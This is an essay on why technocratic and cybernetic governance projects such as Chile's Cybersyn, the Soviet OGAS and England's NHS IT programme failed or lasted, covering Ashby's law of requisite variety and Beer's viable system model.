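# Why technocratic and cybernetic governance experiments failed or endured

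## What were these experiments, and what counts as failing or lasting?

Technocratic and cybernetic governance experiments are attempts by governments to run an economy, a city or a public service by expert judgement, measurement, computer models and feedback. The idea dates from early nineteenth-century France, but most of the well-known attempts came after 1960, when states could afford computers. A coup ended one in Chile, a court halted another in West Germany, and Estonia has run a third since 2001. The record is useful again now that governments are beginning to hand office work to artificial intelligence (AI). AI-administered government, in which AI systems carry out or decide a large share of administrative work, would face many of the same problems, though it might avoid some of them.

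### The basic terms

Technocracy is government in which experts decide by technical criteria, with little role for elections or bargaining. Hardly any state fits that description fully, and Gordon observes in *Technocracy* (2025) that people now apply the word to any arrangement that gives experts significant authority. Singapore is the usual example of a whole government run this way, and central banking is the usual example of a single function. Gordon argues that getting to the top in Singapore takes patronage and connections as well as examination results, so even Singapore fits the definition imperfectly.

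Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its best-known definition in 1948, and the British consultant Stafford Beer later applied it to the management of firms. Feedback is information about results that a person or device uses to correct the next action. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. A central bank similarly adjusts interest rates in response to inflation, although its data arrive late and rely on estimates. Feedback control fails if the information is wrong or if nobody has the authority to act on it.

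Technocracy and cybernetics often appear together, but technocracy concerns who decides, while cybernetics concerns how information reaches the people who decide and what they do with it. Beer, for example, did not want experts at the centre to run everything. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, much of Beer's writing was about how to keep a whole organisation stable while leaving its parts their autonomy.

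Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or figures. A machine operator may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. Beer had this sort of knowledge in mind when he urged the Chilean government to let workers design the models of their own factories, arguing that nobody else knew the plants so well.

Legitimacy is people's acceptance of a government's right to rule. Performance legitimacy comes from the results a government delivers, while procedural legitimacy comes from how it was chosen and how it makes decisions. An elected government that presides over a recession can lose office while the electoral system survives. Technocrats have less procedural legitimacy to rely on when results are poor, because they base their claim to authority on the outcomes their expertise produces, and poor outcomes directly weaken that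 claim.

### From Saint-Simon to the computer

*Saint-Simon y los orígenes del pensamiento tecnocrático* (Martínez Mesa, 2021) traces technocratic thought to France after the wars of the Revolution and the Empire. Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) and his disciples responded to the disorder of the time by appealing to science and its laws. Saint-Simon imagined France losing its nobles, ministers, clergy and people living off investments, and then imagined it losing its leading scientists, engineers and industrialists. He concluded that an agrarian France could not have survived without its old elite, but that the industrial France then emerging could not survive without its engineers. He wanted "parliaments" of experts to replace political institutions, and called their task the "administration of things".

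His followers found something close to a model ruler in Napoleon III, who governed France from the middle of the century. His government commissioned policy studies, began to collect national economic data systematically and rebuilt Paris around broad boulevards. It was also authoritarian, and it fell after Prussia defeated France in 1870. Gordon uses this case to raise a question technocracy has faced ever since, which is whether experts can make radical changes without a strong ruler behind them, and what happens to their neutrality if they cannot.

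The word "technocracy" came later, in 1919, when the Californian engineer William Henry Smyth used it to mean rule by technicians. By then Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had broken factory work into small timed tasks, and the First World War had shown how much more an economy could produce when governments and industrialists planned it together. Howard Scott, a follower of the economist Thorstein Veblen, drew on both to build an American movement. He blamed the Great Depression on the price system and proposed abolishing money and issuing every citizen an equal share of energy certificates, whose total would match the continent's net energy budget. Engineers would run the United States and Canada as a single unit, the "Technate".

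Technocracy dominated the American press's economic coverage for a few months in 1932 and 1933. Interest then collapsed, and a rambling radio address by Scott in January 1933 sped up the decline. Gordon also points to a deeper problem. The plan implied tearing down liberal democracy and the nation-state, yet Scott and his colleagues only vaguely outlined what would replace them. The movement was also hurt by the fact that Herbert Hoover, the president whom voters blamed for the Depression, was an engineer. Soviet engineers who wanted a larger say in industrialisation fared worse. Stalin's government executed one of their leaders, Peter Palchinsky, in 1929 and tried others the following year.

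After 1945 the aim shifted from putting engineers in power to giving governments technical systems to use. Universities set up departments of policy analysis to give politicians technical advice, and computers offered a way to process more information than the staff of any ministry could read. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov took charge of an institute of cybernetics in Kiev and began work on a national network for the planned economy, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. He argued for it before the Politburo on 1 October 1970, and the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development's *The Soviet InterNyet* opens with that meeting. Nine months later Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official at Chile's state development corporation, wrote to Beer asking for help managing newly nationalised industries.

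The philosopher Hans Lenk saw this as a new kind of technocracy. In the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy*, he distinguishes rule by experts from rule through procedures and computer systems, where no individual or group would govern in the ordinary sense. He doubted that optimisation could replace politics, however fast the computer, because political decisions require people to weigh competing values as well as facts.

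### The main cases

Seven cases from the computer age cover most of the ways in which such projects have ended.

| Case | Dates | Aim | How it ended | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersyn, Chile | 1971–1973 | Manage nationalised industry with daily production data | A military coup overthrew the government | Beer's viable system model, a scheme of five functions that any organisation needs in order to survive |
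| OGAS, Soviet Union | 1962–1970; advocacy until 1982 | Link the planned economy through a national computer network | The leadership refused the money for the full network | Separate computer systems in factories and at the state planning committee |
| Health targets, England | From 2000; star ratings 2001–2005 | Cut waiting times by setting limits and publishing hospitals' results | Ministers dropped the star ratings but kept many of the limits | Maximum waiting times |
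| NHS computer programme, England | 2002–2011 | Give the health service shared electronic records and networks | The government split it into its component parts | The Spine data network, electronic prescriptions, secure email |
| *Urban Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth* | 1969 and 1972 | Simulate the growth and decline of a city, then of the world economy | Critics attacked the assumptions, and few governments acted on the results | System dynamics, the simulation method behind both |
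| West German census | Planned for 1983, held in 1987 | Count the population and update official registers | The Constitutional Court stopped the first attempt; a revised census met a boycott | Informational self-determination, a right to decide in principle how one's personal data are disclosed and used |
| X-Road, Estonia | Since 2001 | Let public bodies exchange data securely without one central database | Still running | The whole system, which other countries have also adopted |

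### Three meanings of failure

People say a project failed when it did not work, when it worked but someone abandoned it or shut it down, or when it worked and did harm. The distinction matters because better engineering might fix a system that does not work, but it would not have stopped the 1973 coup that ended Chile's Project Cybersyn.

The detailed patient records in the NHS programme come closest to a purely technical failure. The Department of Health signed contracts worth £3.1 billion with the supplier CSC to provide them to 220 trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services, in the North, Midlands and East of England. By 2013 it expected only 22 trusts to take CSC's system, Lorenzo, according to UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013). CSC delivered late, but the Department also could not provide the 160 trusts it had promised to make available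 for the system. Low take-up can therefore reflect a product that does not work or one that its intended users do not want.

Cybersyn is the usual example of a system that worked and then stopped for outside reasons. Truck owners tried to paralyse Chile with a strike in October 1972, and the government used the project's telex network to direct fuel and raw materials. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Eleven months later, a coup ended the project along with the government. The strike provides good evidence that the telex network worked, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the design, which included forecasting software, an economic simulator and a control room.

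England's health targets count partly as harmful. Waiting times fell, but some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could be sure of treating them within the four-hour target. Officials at the centre can't easily see this kind of damage, because the figures they receive are the ones that have improved.

Some projects fit none of these descriptions because they were never tried. Nobody built the full OGAS network, and no engineer ever governed a Technate. Such cases can provide a good deal of evidence about how officials and voters treat ambitious plans, but almost none about whether the plans would have worked.

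The verdict can also depend on the date of the audit. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) sets out the government's own figures for the NHS programme, in 2004–05 prices. Costs to March 2011 were £6.4 billion, against benefits of £2.7 billion. A year later, costs had reached £7.3 billion and benefits an estimated £3.7 billion. Over the whole life of the systems, the Department forecast costs of £9.8 billion and benefits of £10.7 billion, which would make the programme a modest success. Auditors had reason to distrust this forecast because about two-thirds of the benefits still lay in the future, the Department had made no systematic allowance for optimism, and the totals left out all future costs and benefits of Lorenzo. The result also could not be compared with the original promise, because the Department had never set a full baseline.

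### When the parts outlive the whole

The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the NHS programme, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee treated as a fiasco, but three services that began in the programme outlasted it. NHS England's *Digital, Data and Technology Transformation* (2025) reports that the Spine, the network that connects the health service's records and applications, handles 1.4 billion transactions a month. The electronic prescription service covered 97% of general practices, and 1.6 million staff had access to the shared email and office software.

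What counts as lasting is also ambiguous. The Spine in use today is not the original software; Rahulan and Burton's *What does the future NHS Spine look like* dates the current version to 2014. Engineers could replace the technology while keeping the function that thousands of organisations had come to depend on. The patient records, by contrast, remained unfinished long after the programme had ended. In March 2025, 19 trusts had no electronic record system, 105 had one that needed upgrading or replacing, and 81 met the national standard.

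OGAS left fragments too. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* quotes the historian Benjamin Peters, who describes a project that had splintered by the 1980s into unconnected local factory control systems. Factories got computers, but OGAS was meant to connect them, so it would be generous to call this partial success. In the American technocrats' case, the organisation outlived its purpose: Scott's group was still publishing newsletters in the 1970s, decades after any prospect of a Technate had vanished. Any claim that an experiment "endured" therefore has to specify whether the institution, its purpose or only some useful components survived.

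### The selection problem

Famous cases are a poor sample because researchers write about what is documented, and scandals produce the most documents. Between 2006 and 2013, the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and a Cabinet Office review team together produced nine official examinations of the NHS programme. The Spine's monthly traffic, by comparison, takes up part of one sentence in slides for a board meeting.

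The label "experiment" adds to the distortion. National statistics are as technocratic as anything in the table, because experts decide what to count and governments adjust policy to the figures. But they became routine, so few people call them an experiment. Systematic economic data collection outlived Napoleon III's empire, yet it seldom appears in arguments about whether expert rule works. Central banking gets more attention, but mostly when inflation rises. A count of the famous cases would therefore overstate how often such projects fail, and nobody has the list of uneventful ones needed to calculate the true rate.

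The cases can still show how things go wrong. Comparisons within a single programme are especially useful because much of the political setting stays the same. For example, one department launched secure email and detailed patient records under the same programme, and only the email spread easily.

Evidence of success has its own bias because it often comes from the people who run the system. NHS England reports that highly digitised trusts spend 13% less per admitted patient episode than others. Better software may explain some of that gap, but well-managed hospitals may also spend less anyway and happen to buy better software. The comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations.

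## How much complexity can a government control?

Email spread much more easily than patient records through the English health service, perhaps partly because it does much the same job for a surgeon as for a payroll clerk. A patient record has to suit surgeons, midwives and pharmacists, who all work differently. Cybernetics describes this as a difference in variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. A regulator is any person, device or office that tries to keep results within bounds, and in 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on how much variety a regulator can deal with. Beer built his theory of management on that limit.

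### The law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) models regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees this choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. With three columns, each outcome can therefore appear in at most three rows, and nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes however well the regulator plays. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

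Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In words, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus that of responses. This is the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a welfare office sorts households by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone is disabled and whether the rent is overdue. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. The office can make four yes-or-no decisions about each household, such as whether to pay a housing supplement, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible responses. Measured in bits, the situations have a variety of 10 and the responses a variety of 4, so the outcomes must have a variety of at least 6, or 64 different results. Cleverer staff couldn't get below 64 with the same 16 responses, but each extra yes-or-no decision would halve the minimum.

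If only one result is acceptable, it appears at most once in each of the 16 columns, so the office can achieve it in at most 16 of the 1,024 situations.

A regulator also has to know which response to use, and Ashby showed that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of his exercises concerns a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what complete regulation would need. Orders form a second bottleneck, since a general who dictated 500 bits a minute for twelve hours would issue only 360,000. A ministry faces both limits, one on the reports it can take in and one on the instructions it can send out. (The economist Friedrich Hayek's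 objection to central planning was a different one, that much of the relevant knowledge never reaches a report at all.)

### Ways round the limit

Real welfare offices do better than the example suggests because the no-repeat condition rarely holds. A payment large enough to feed any family brings a household with one child and a household with three to the same result. Ashby covered this case too. If each response brings k disturbances to the same outcome, the bound becomes:

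V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

With k = 8, the office's minimum number of outcomes falls from 64 to 1,024 ÷ (8 × 16) = 8. With k = 64, it falls to one, and the law no longer rules out perfect regulation.

Ashby gives a tortoise's shell as an example of a defence that works without choosing a response, because it reduces different bites and blows to much the same harmless bump. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, adds the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Some of the most successful public services work like the shell, such as sewers, which protect households without anyone having to find out how those households differ.

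Disturbances may also be less varied than they appear. If only 128 of the 1,024 combinations of household facts ever occur, the minimum falls to 8 outcomes even under the strict condition. Ashby thought finding such regularities was the main hope for anyone with fixed resources and a very large system to regulate. The alternatives were to enlarge the regulator or lower the standard.

Ashby ignored these qualifications in his best-known political example, arguing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That is reasonable as a limit on what one person could read and decide, but the police and the party had capacities of their own. Fear also makes very different people obey, so a regime that wants only obedience can manage with far fewer responses than one that wants each of those people to prosper.

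### Does a good regulator need a model?

An office must know something about the system it regulates to exploit its regularities. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, tried to prove that this knowledge must amount to a model. They consider a system's states, a regulator's responses, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. Entropy is 1 bit if two outcomes each occur half the time, about 0.97 bits if they occur 60% and 40% of the time, and zero if the same outcome always occurs.

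The proof works by contradiction. If the best possible regulator sometimes responded to the same state in ways that led to different outcomes, it could switch some of its choices to the response whose outcome was already more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been the best. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without loss. This leaves a fixed rule assigning one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby count a regulator that follows such a rule as a model of the system. They admitted that other regulators might perform equally well without being models, but only by being needlessly complicated.

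The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator already sees the true state of the system, and that a rule which merely copied this state would qualify as a "model". Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a policy that left every household destitute would have an entropy of zero.

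Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator has only data about the system and is judged by the expected benefit it achieves. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each possible state from the data and acted on those probabilities alone, though it need not do so internally.

The second step adds conditions under which it must. Information has to arrive in two batches, so that the regulator stores something from the first until the second arrives. The regulator has to store as little as it can while still deciding optimally. The second batch must also allow for enough different problems that any difference in the probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores has to be equivalent to the full set of probabilities.

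Similarly, a health service preparing for winter doesn't know in October whether January will bring an influenza epidemic or a strike, so it has reason to keep information relevant to both. But no ministry decides optimally or stores only the bare minimum. The repaired theorem supports keeping general-purpose knowledge, but it falls well short of proving that a ministry needs a computer simulation.

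*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different definition, under which an agent is a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment will stay within acceptable bounds indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as new information arrives.

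This version covers many more cases, including simple robots that seem to have no model, but the model may be trivial, and the observer supplies both the goal and the interpretation. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that a government "has a model" of its economy in this sense unless we also know how detailed the model is.

### Beer's five functions in a health service

A health minister faces more combinations of illness, patient and local crisis than any ministry could list. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, argues that the environment has more variety than the organisation, and the organisation has more than its managers. Espejo was operations director of Cybersyn and has worked on Beer's ideas ever since. Both propose that people close to a problem deal with most of it themselves, so that managers face only what is left.

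Filters and amplifiers then handle the remainder. A filter reduces the variety that travels upwards, for example when a weekly report turns thousands of cases into a few totals. An amplifier increases the effect of what travels down, for example when one training course changes what thousands of nurses can do. Espejo notes that changes outside the organisation can also help. If people deal with more health problems within their own communities, less variety reaches the health service.

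The viable system model describes the functions an organisation needs for this to work. In a regional health service, System 1 consists of the units that treat patients, such as hospitals, general practices and ambulance crews. System 2 coordinates these units so that they don't disrupt one another. If two crowded hospitals each divert ambulances to the other, for example, crews could be sent back and forth between them. A shared display of free beds and an agreed rule for transfers would prevent this without anyone at the centre giving an order.

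System 3 manages the whole service in the present. It divides money and staff among the units and agrees with each one on what that unit will deliver in return. System 3 gets most of its information about the units from their own reports, so Beer gave it a separate audit channel, usually written 3*. Inspectors might read a sample of case notes or visit a ward unannounced.

System 4 monitors outside and future changes, such as an ageing population or an epidemic abroad. Conant and Ashby argue that this is worthwhile because a regulator that reacts only to errors has to let some error happen first. They describe a cow standing in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold, and its body starts to warm up before its blood has cooled. A health service that orders vaccine only after its wards fill lacks this early response.

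System 5 decides policy and settles conflicts between Systems 3 and 4. In a health service, the managers running today's wards will usually want to spend money on beds, while the planners will want to spend it on prevention. Someone has to choose between them based on what the service is for. Espejo sees this role more as arranging a conversation between the two sides than as issuing commands.

The scheme repeats at every level. A hospital is one unit in the region's System 1, but it also has five functions of its own, and so does a surgical department inside it. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, compares this to Russian dolls. Under Beer's rule, a higher level should intervene only as far as it must to hold the whole together. A regional office that followed the rule would set the procedure for transferring patients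 and let each hospital decide how to staff its wards.

Beer also wanted certain alarm signals to bypass the ordinary filters. He called them algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If the infection rate on a hospital ward passes an agreed threshold, for example, the signal goes first to the ward's staff, who have a fixed time to respond. If the rate stays high, the signal goes to the hospital's board and then to the region, without waiting for the next monthly report. The delay protects the ward's autonomy, and the automatic escalation makes the problem harder to hide, as long as staff record infections honestly.

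### Measurement and prediction

Nobody can measure a country's variety as neatly as the welfare example suggests, because the number depends on which distinctions an observer draws. If the office adds an eleventh yes-or-no question to its form, the variety of households doubles to 2,048, though the households haven't changed. Responses are just as hard to count, because a caseworker with discretion over a payment has as many possible responses as there are amounts.

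Espejo draws seven lines for the variety of the environment, three for what reaches the organisation and one for what reaches its managers. He calls this measure "impressionistic" and doesn't try to quantify variety.

Counting variety works better in narrow settings. Ashby's example is a press photographer who meets twenty distinct combinations of exposure and distance, and so needs a camera with at least twenty settings. A ministry could similarly compare the types of case a benefits computer accepts with the types its staff meet. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to whole institutions and nations "more art than science", which seems fair.

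No test can refute the law itself, because it is a theorem about the arrangement of a table. According to *Design and Simulation of Production and Maintenance Management Applying the Viable System Model*, the model's five functions are necessary and sufficient for an organisation to preserve its identity. This is a bolder claim, and in principle researchers could test it by looking for organisations that lack one of the functions and survive anyway. In practice, an analyst can nearly always find somebody who performs the missing function informally, or decide after a collapse that one of the five must have been defective. Thomas, who defends Beer, concedes that it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model of a social organisation. To derive a prediction from the model, researchers would have to rate the functions before they knew which organisations had survived.

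Espejo relies mainly on professional experience. His consultancy, which Beer chaired for many years, worked for companies including Hoechst and 3M, and he reports that its clients cared more about understanding their own structure than about the software. This is decent evidence that managers find the model helps them think. A review of *Organizational Systems*, the textbook Espejo wrote with Alfonso Reyes, describes the model in similarly modest terms, as a "problem solving heuristic".

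Uruguay's URUCIB project came close to testing what the viable system model adds. Its engineers adapted Cybersyn's statistical software to track performance figures for President Julio María Sanguinetti, but made little use of the model. Espejo believes the project influenced national decisions but missed the point, because such a system may make a society more efficient without making it more effective. He offers no measure of effectiveness, however, so the case doesn't show what the model would have added.

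Some recent work uses the theory in ways that don't require calculating an organisation's variety. *The organizational digital shadow of the certified cancer center* proposes continuously checking a centre's records against its certification requirements, instead of relying on yearly inspections. It uses Ashby and Beer to argue that no digital representation can match the variety of a whole organisation, so the designers have to choose what to leave out. It also warns of "surveillance by dashboard" if managers only use the results to check on staff and never discuss the results with them.

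### Who sets the purpose?

Ashby assumed throughout his book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". That assumption is harmless for an incubator, but in politics people usually disagree about the goal. Ashby also showed that a perfect regulator gives whoever chooses its target complete control over the outcome. Better regulation therefore strengthens whoever is in charge.

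The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed this objection in 1981, using Cybersyn as his example. He borrowed Immanuel Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides decisions about what ought to be. Ulrich argued that the viable system model offers only theoretical reason. It describes how an organisation can keep itself stable, which he called intrinsic control, but leaves out intrinsic motivation, the members' own responsibility for choosing their ends. The model would help Chilean workers meet production goals but not question them. Thomas quotes Ulrich's conclusion that the government's purpose was democratic socialism but the tool was closer to "managerial fascism".

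Thomas replies that the critics' idea of freedom is too narrow. He follows the philosopher A. J. Ayer in distinguishing the obstacles to doing what one wants, the range of choices available, and who or what sets that range. Salvador Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chilean children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher production could have widened their families' choices, so Ulrich was too quick to dismiss it as mere efficiency.

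Thomas is less convincing on who sets the range. He argues that the model is value-free, like any scientific description, and that Allende believed in institutions that let citizens change their government peacefully. But Ulrich's complaint was that the model gives no guidance on values. Any protection for Chileans came from their constitution and Allende's convictions, and another government could have used the same model without either.

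Espejo tries to include the choice of purpose in the model. In his version, policy makers answer to the people who own the organisation, and its members help form its purposes through discussion. But he also has policy makers work out who should take part, which leaves the centre with considerable control over those discussions. Espejo says that Cybersyn's democratic vision remains a utopia.

A more sympathetic reading starts from Beer's view of knowledge. Pickering argues in *The science of the unknowable* that all of Beer's projects rest on the idea that the world can always surprise us and that we can never dominate it by knowing it. A designer who took this seriously would leave room for objections that nobody at the centre had expected. But a ministry can buy the reporting system without accepting that its knowledge is limited. *Digital twins and systemic acceleration* raises a similar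 worry about digital twins, which are computer models of a real city or organisation, updated with live data. It argues that the cybernetic idea of control turns the use of these models into an optimisation problem, when it should feed into public debate.

Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) defends Beer on different ground. It describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which decisions follow from a rule or procedure and the people affected can't reach anyone with the power to change them. A passenger encounters one when complaining about a cancelled flight to a desk clerk who has no say over the airline's policy. On this view, the main danger is a centre that has cut itself off from news of the harm it does, and Beer's alarm signals are a way to get that news through. The signals would help a patient whose operation went wrong, but they would do much less for a citizen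 who thinks the health service has the wrong priorities, because they go off only when results depart from a purpose that someone else has already chosen.

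## Did Chile's Cybersyn fail, or did it fall with its government?

Beer's ideas got their fullest national trial in Chile, but the coup of September 1973 ended it before the team could finish the system. The coup may not explain everything Cybersyn didn't achieve, because parts of the system had already run for up to eighteen months, long enough to see which ones people used and which they ignored.

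The Chilean government wanted help because it had acquired companies faster than it could manage them. By the end of 1971 it had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other important companies. Medina (2014) reports in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's original list, partly because workers sometimes seized factories without permission. The government put appointees called interventors in charge and divided these posts among the coalition's parties, with little regard for competence. Some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party. When Beer presented his plan in November 1971, President Allende asked for a system that would decentralise, involve workers and cut bureaucracy.

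### From the factory floor to a warning

Cybersyn had four parts, which reached very different stages.

| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, a telex network | Carry messages and daily figures between firms and the state development corporation, CORFO | In regular use |
| Cyberstride, statistical software | Spot unusual changes in a factory's figures | Running, but often too slow to be useful |
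| CHECO, an economic simulator | Let officials try out policies on a model of the economy | Experimental |
| Operations room | Display information to senior officials making decisions | A prototype that never entered service |

Chile had fewer than fifty computers in 1968, and the national computer company could spare the Cybersyn team time on only one of its four mainframes. But the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. These machines send typed text over a communications line, so the team could connect factories across the country without giving each one a computer.

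Suppose the government had taken over a textile mill. Engineers would visit, draw a flow chart of production and choose about five key indicators, such as raw materials used and cloth produced. They would also track the share of workers absent, as a measure of "social unease". For each indicator, they would set a normal range and decide how long the mill should have to fix a problem before it was reported to higher levels.

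Each day, someone at the mill would send the latest figures by telex to CORFO, which passed them to the computer company. Cyberstride filtered out values in the normal range and compared the rest with the mill's earlier figures. It used Bayesian forecasting, which assigns probabilities to competing explanations and revises them as data arrive. If absences jumped from 5% to 12%, for example, the cause might be a passing event, a lasting change or the start of a trend. A second day at 12% would make a passing event less likely, while 15% and then 19% would suggest a trend.

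Like Beer's other alarm signals, the warnings were meant to go up a level only if the problem lasted. They would go first to the mill's interventor, then to CORFO's textile committee, and then to CORFO's general management. Senior officials would meet in the operations room to discuss the hardest cases. Beer called choosing how long to wait before each step "designing freedom".

The staff didn't follow this sequence. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in his notes on Medina's later book, quotes a different version, in which operators alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. The accounts disagree about whether the factory received a warning, but in both, it had no time to act alone. This may have been a shortcut in an unfinished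 system, but the factories' autonomy still depended on staff at the centre choosing to wait.

The simulator and the operations room were much further from practical use. A team in Britain built the simulator, CHECO, in DYNAMO, a simulation language from Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tests against Chilean statistics gave disappointing results, which Beer's team blamed on the age of the data. A poor model could have produced the same results, and CHECO never got far enough to show which explanation was right. Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker had consulted CHECO.

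The operations room had seven fibreglass chairs with large buttons in the armrests that controlled slide projectors behind the walls. Beer hoped the large buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees as well as officials. Graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand, so the room couldn't show live data. Allende visited on 30 December 1972 and pressed a button, but officials never used the room to run the economy.

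### Late figures and absent workers

By May 1973, 26.7% of nationalised firms had joined Cybersyn to some extent, and these firms earned half of the sector's revenue. Allende gave this figure to Congress, and it probably overstates how much managers relied on the system. The team had won over some managers by offering free telex machines, and private factory owners asked to join for the same reason. The team struggled constantly to get managers to send figures every day.

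Cybersyn's late warnings gave managers less reason to report promptly, and late reports delayed the next warnings further. *Beer's ideas* repeats a story about a cement factory manager who noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to sort it out. Cybersyn's warning arrived several days later. Espejo concedes that data and reports took a few days to get through, which the team called "almost real time".

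A delay of a few days was still a huge improvement for the central government, which had previously waited six months for economic statistics. After the October 1972 strike, CORFO used the telex network to compile a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks for the presidential palace, and it was still doing so in September 1973. A warning that arrived a few days late could be useless to a factory manager, while a national summary with the same delay could still be useful to a minister, so in practice the system served the central government better than the factories.

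Workers were even less involved. The engineers had instructions to build their models with workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or dealt only with management. One engineer called the modelling "top down" and said it did not involve speaking to the person at the mill or spinning machine. *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes that remark from a *New Yorker* article, which also reports that Beer was frustrated enough to consider resigning. The team prepared training for workers, but the project ended before the training could have much effect, and most workers never learned that the system existed.

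Medina concludes that Cybersyn was not a complete failure, because it helped the government respond to strikes and follow a rapidly changing economy. Shalizi is more sceptical and thinks the finished system would have been an early version of a manager's dashboard, a display of performance figures with alerts. It could have alerted officials to a coal shortage at a factory, but someone would still have had to find the coal. He therefore rejects the idea that Cybersyn was a decentralised planning system or could have replaced markets.

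These verdicts are closer than they look, because Medina asks whether the system helped a government in crisis, while Shalizi asks whether it lived up to its admirers' claims. Shalizi also takes most of his facts from Medina's book, so the two should not count as independent evidence. He seems right on the narrower question of what Cybersyn did as a planning tool, because its alerts provided no way to match one factory's needs with another's output.

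He also raises a problem that the project may not have lasted long enough to face. Managers could have altered their figures to hide trouble or get easier goals, but they had little reason to while the figures had few consequences. That might have changed, since workers at Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, were already using the production figures to argue for bonuses.

### The October 1972 strike

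The telex network's main test came in October 1972, when an association of 40,000 independent truck owners stopped work across the country to oppose the creation of a state trucking enterprise. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and blocked roads, sometimes violently. Other business associations joined in and locked out their workers. According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), the US government gave the strikers substantial financial support.

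The strike was resistance by an economic elite, although many of the truck owners ran small businesses and some student and peasant organisations also took part. The strikers could stop the country because they and their allies owned its trucks, shops and private factories. They opposed nationalisation, and there is little sign that they objected to cybernetics. Press attacks on Cybersyn as a "Big Brother" system began later, in January 1973.

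Fernando Flores, the official who had recruited Beer, proposed a command centre in the presidential palace, with separate centres for transport, energy, food supply and other needs. Telex machines connected the centres, and Beer described the noise of twenty running at once in CORFO's industrial centre. Officials used the messages to direct supplies, find available trucks and learn which roads were open. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, recalled coordinating 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 strikers.

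Beer's estimate of 2,000 telex messages a day does not measure how much food or fuel reached people. Silva was recalling events from about thirty years earlier, so his account may be inexact. Two hundred trucks were only 0.5% of 40,000, so the loyal fleet could have protected some urgent deliveries but could not have replaced normal transport.

Cybernetic theory also seems to deserve little credit for the result. Shalizi notes that the emergency operation seems to have made no use of Cyberstride or the operations room. He thinks the main advantage of telex over the telephone was the written record, and that telegrams would have worked too. He may underestimate the value of having a network already in place when the strike began, but his account does show that the government needed only a small part of Cybersyn.

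The strike ended on 2 November, after Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet as a political compromise. People who used the network, including some from outside the project, believed that it had helped the government survive until then. It most plausibly gave the government time and a better bargaining position. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network could still locate trucks and open roads, but it could not stop attacks on the vehicles. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

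Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the first strike. Flores became economy minister and decided that technology could do little about inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of a coup. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and eventually the whole process of government. In February 1973 Beer wrote that their relationship had almost completely collapsed. Flores, Cybersyn's most important sponsor, was therefore giving it less attention seven months before the government fell.

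### What can the coup tell us?

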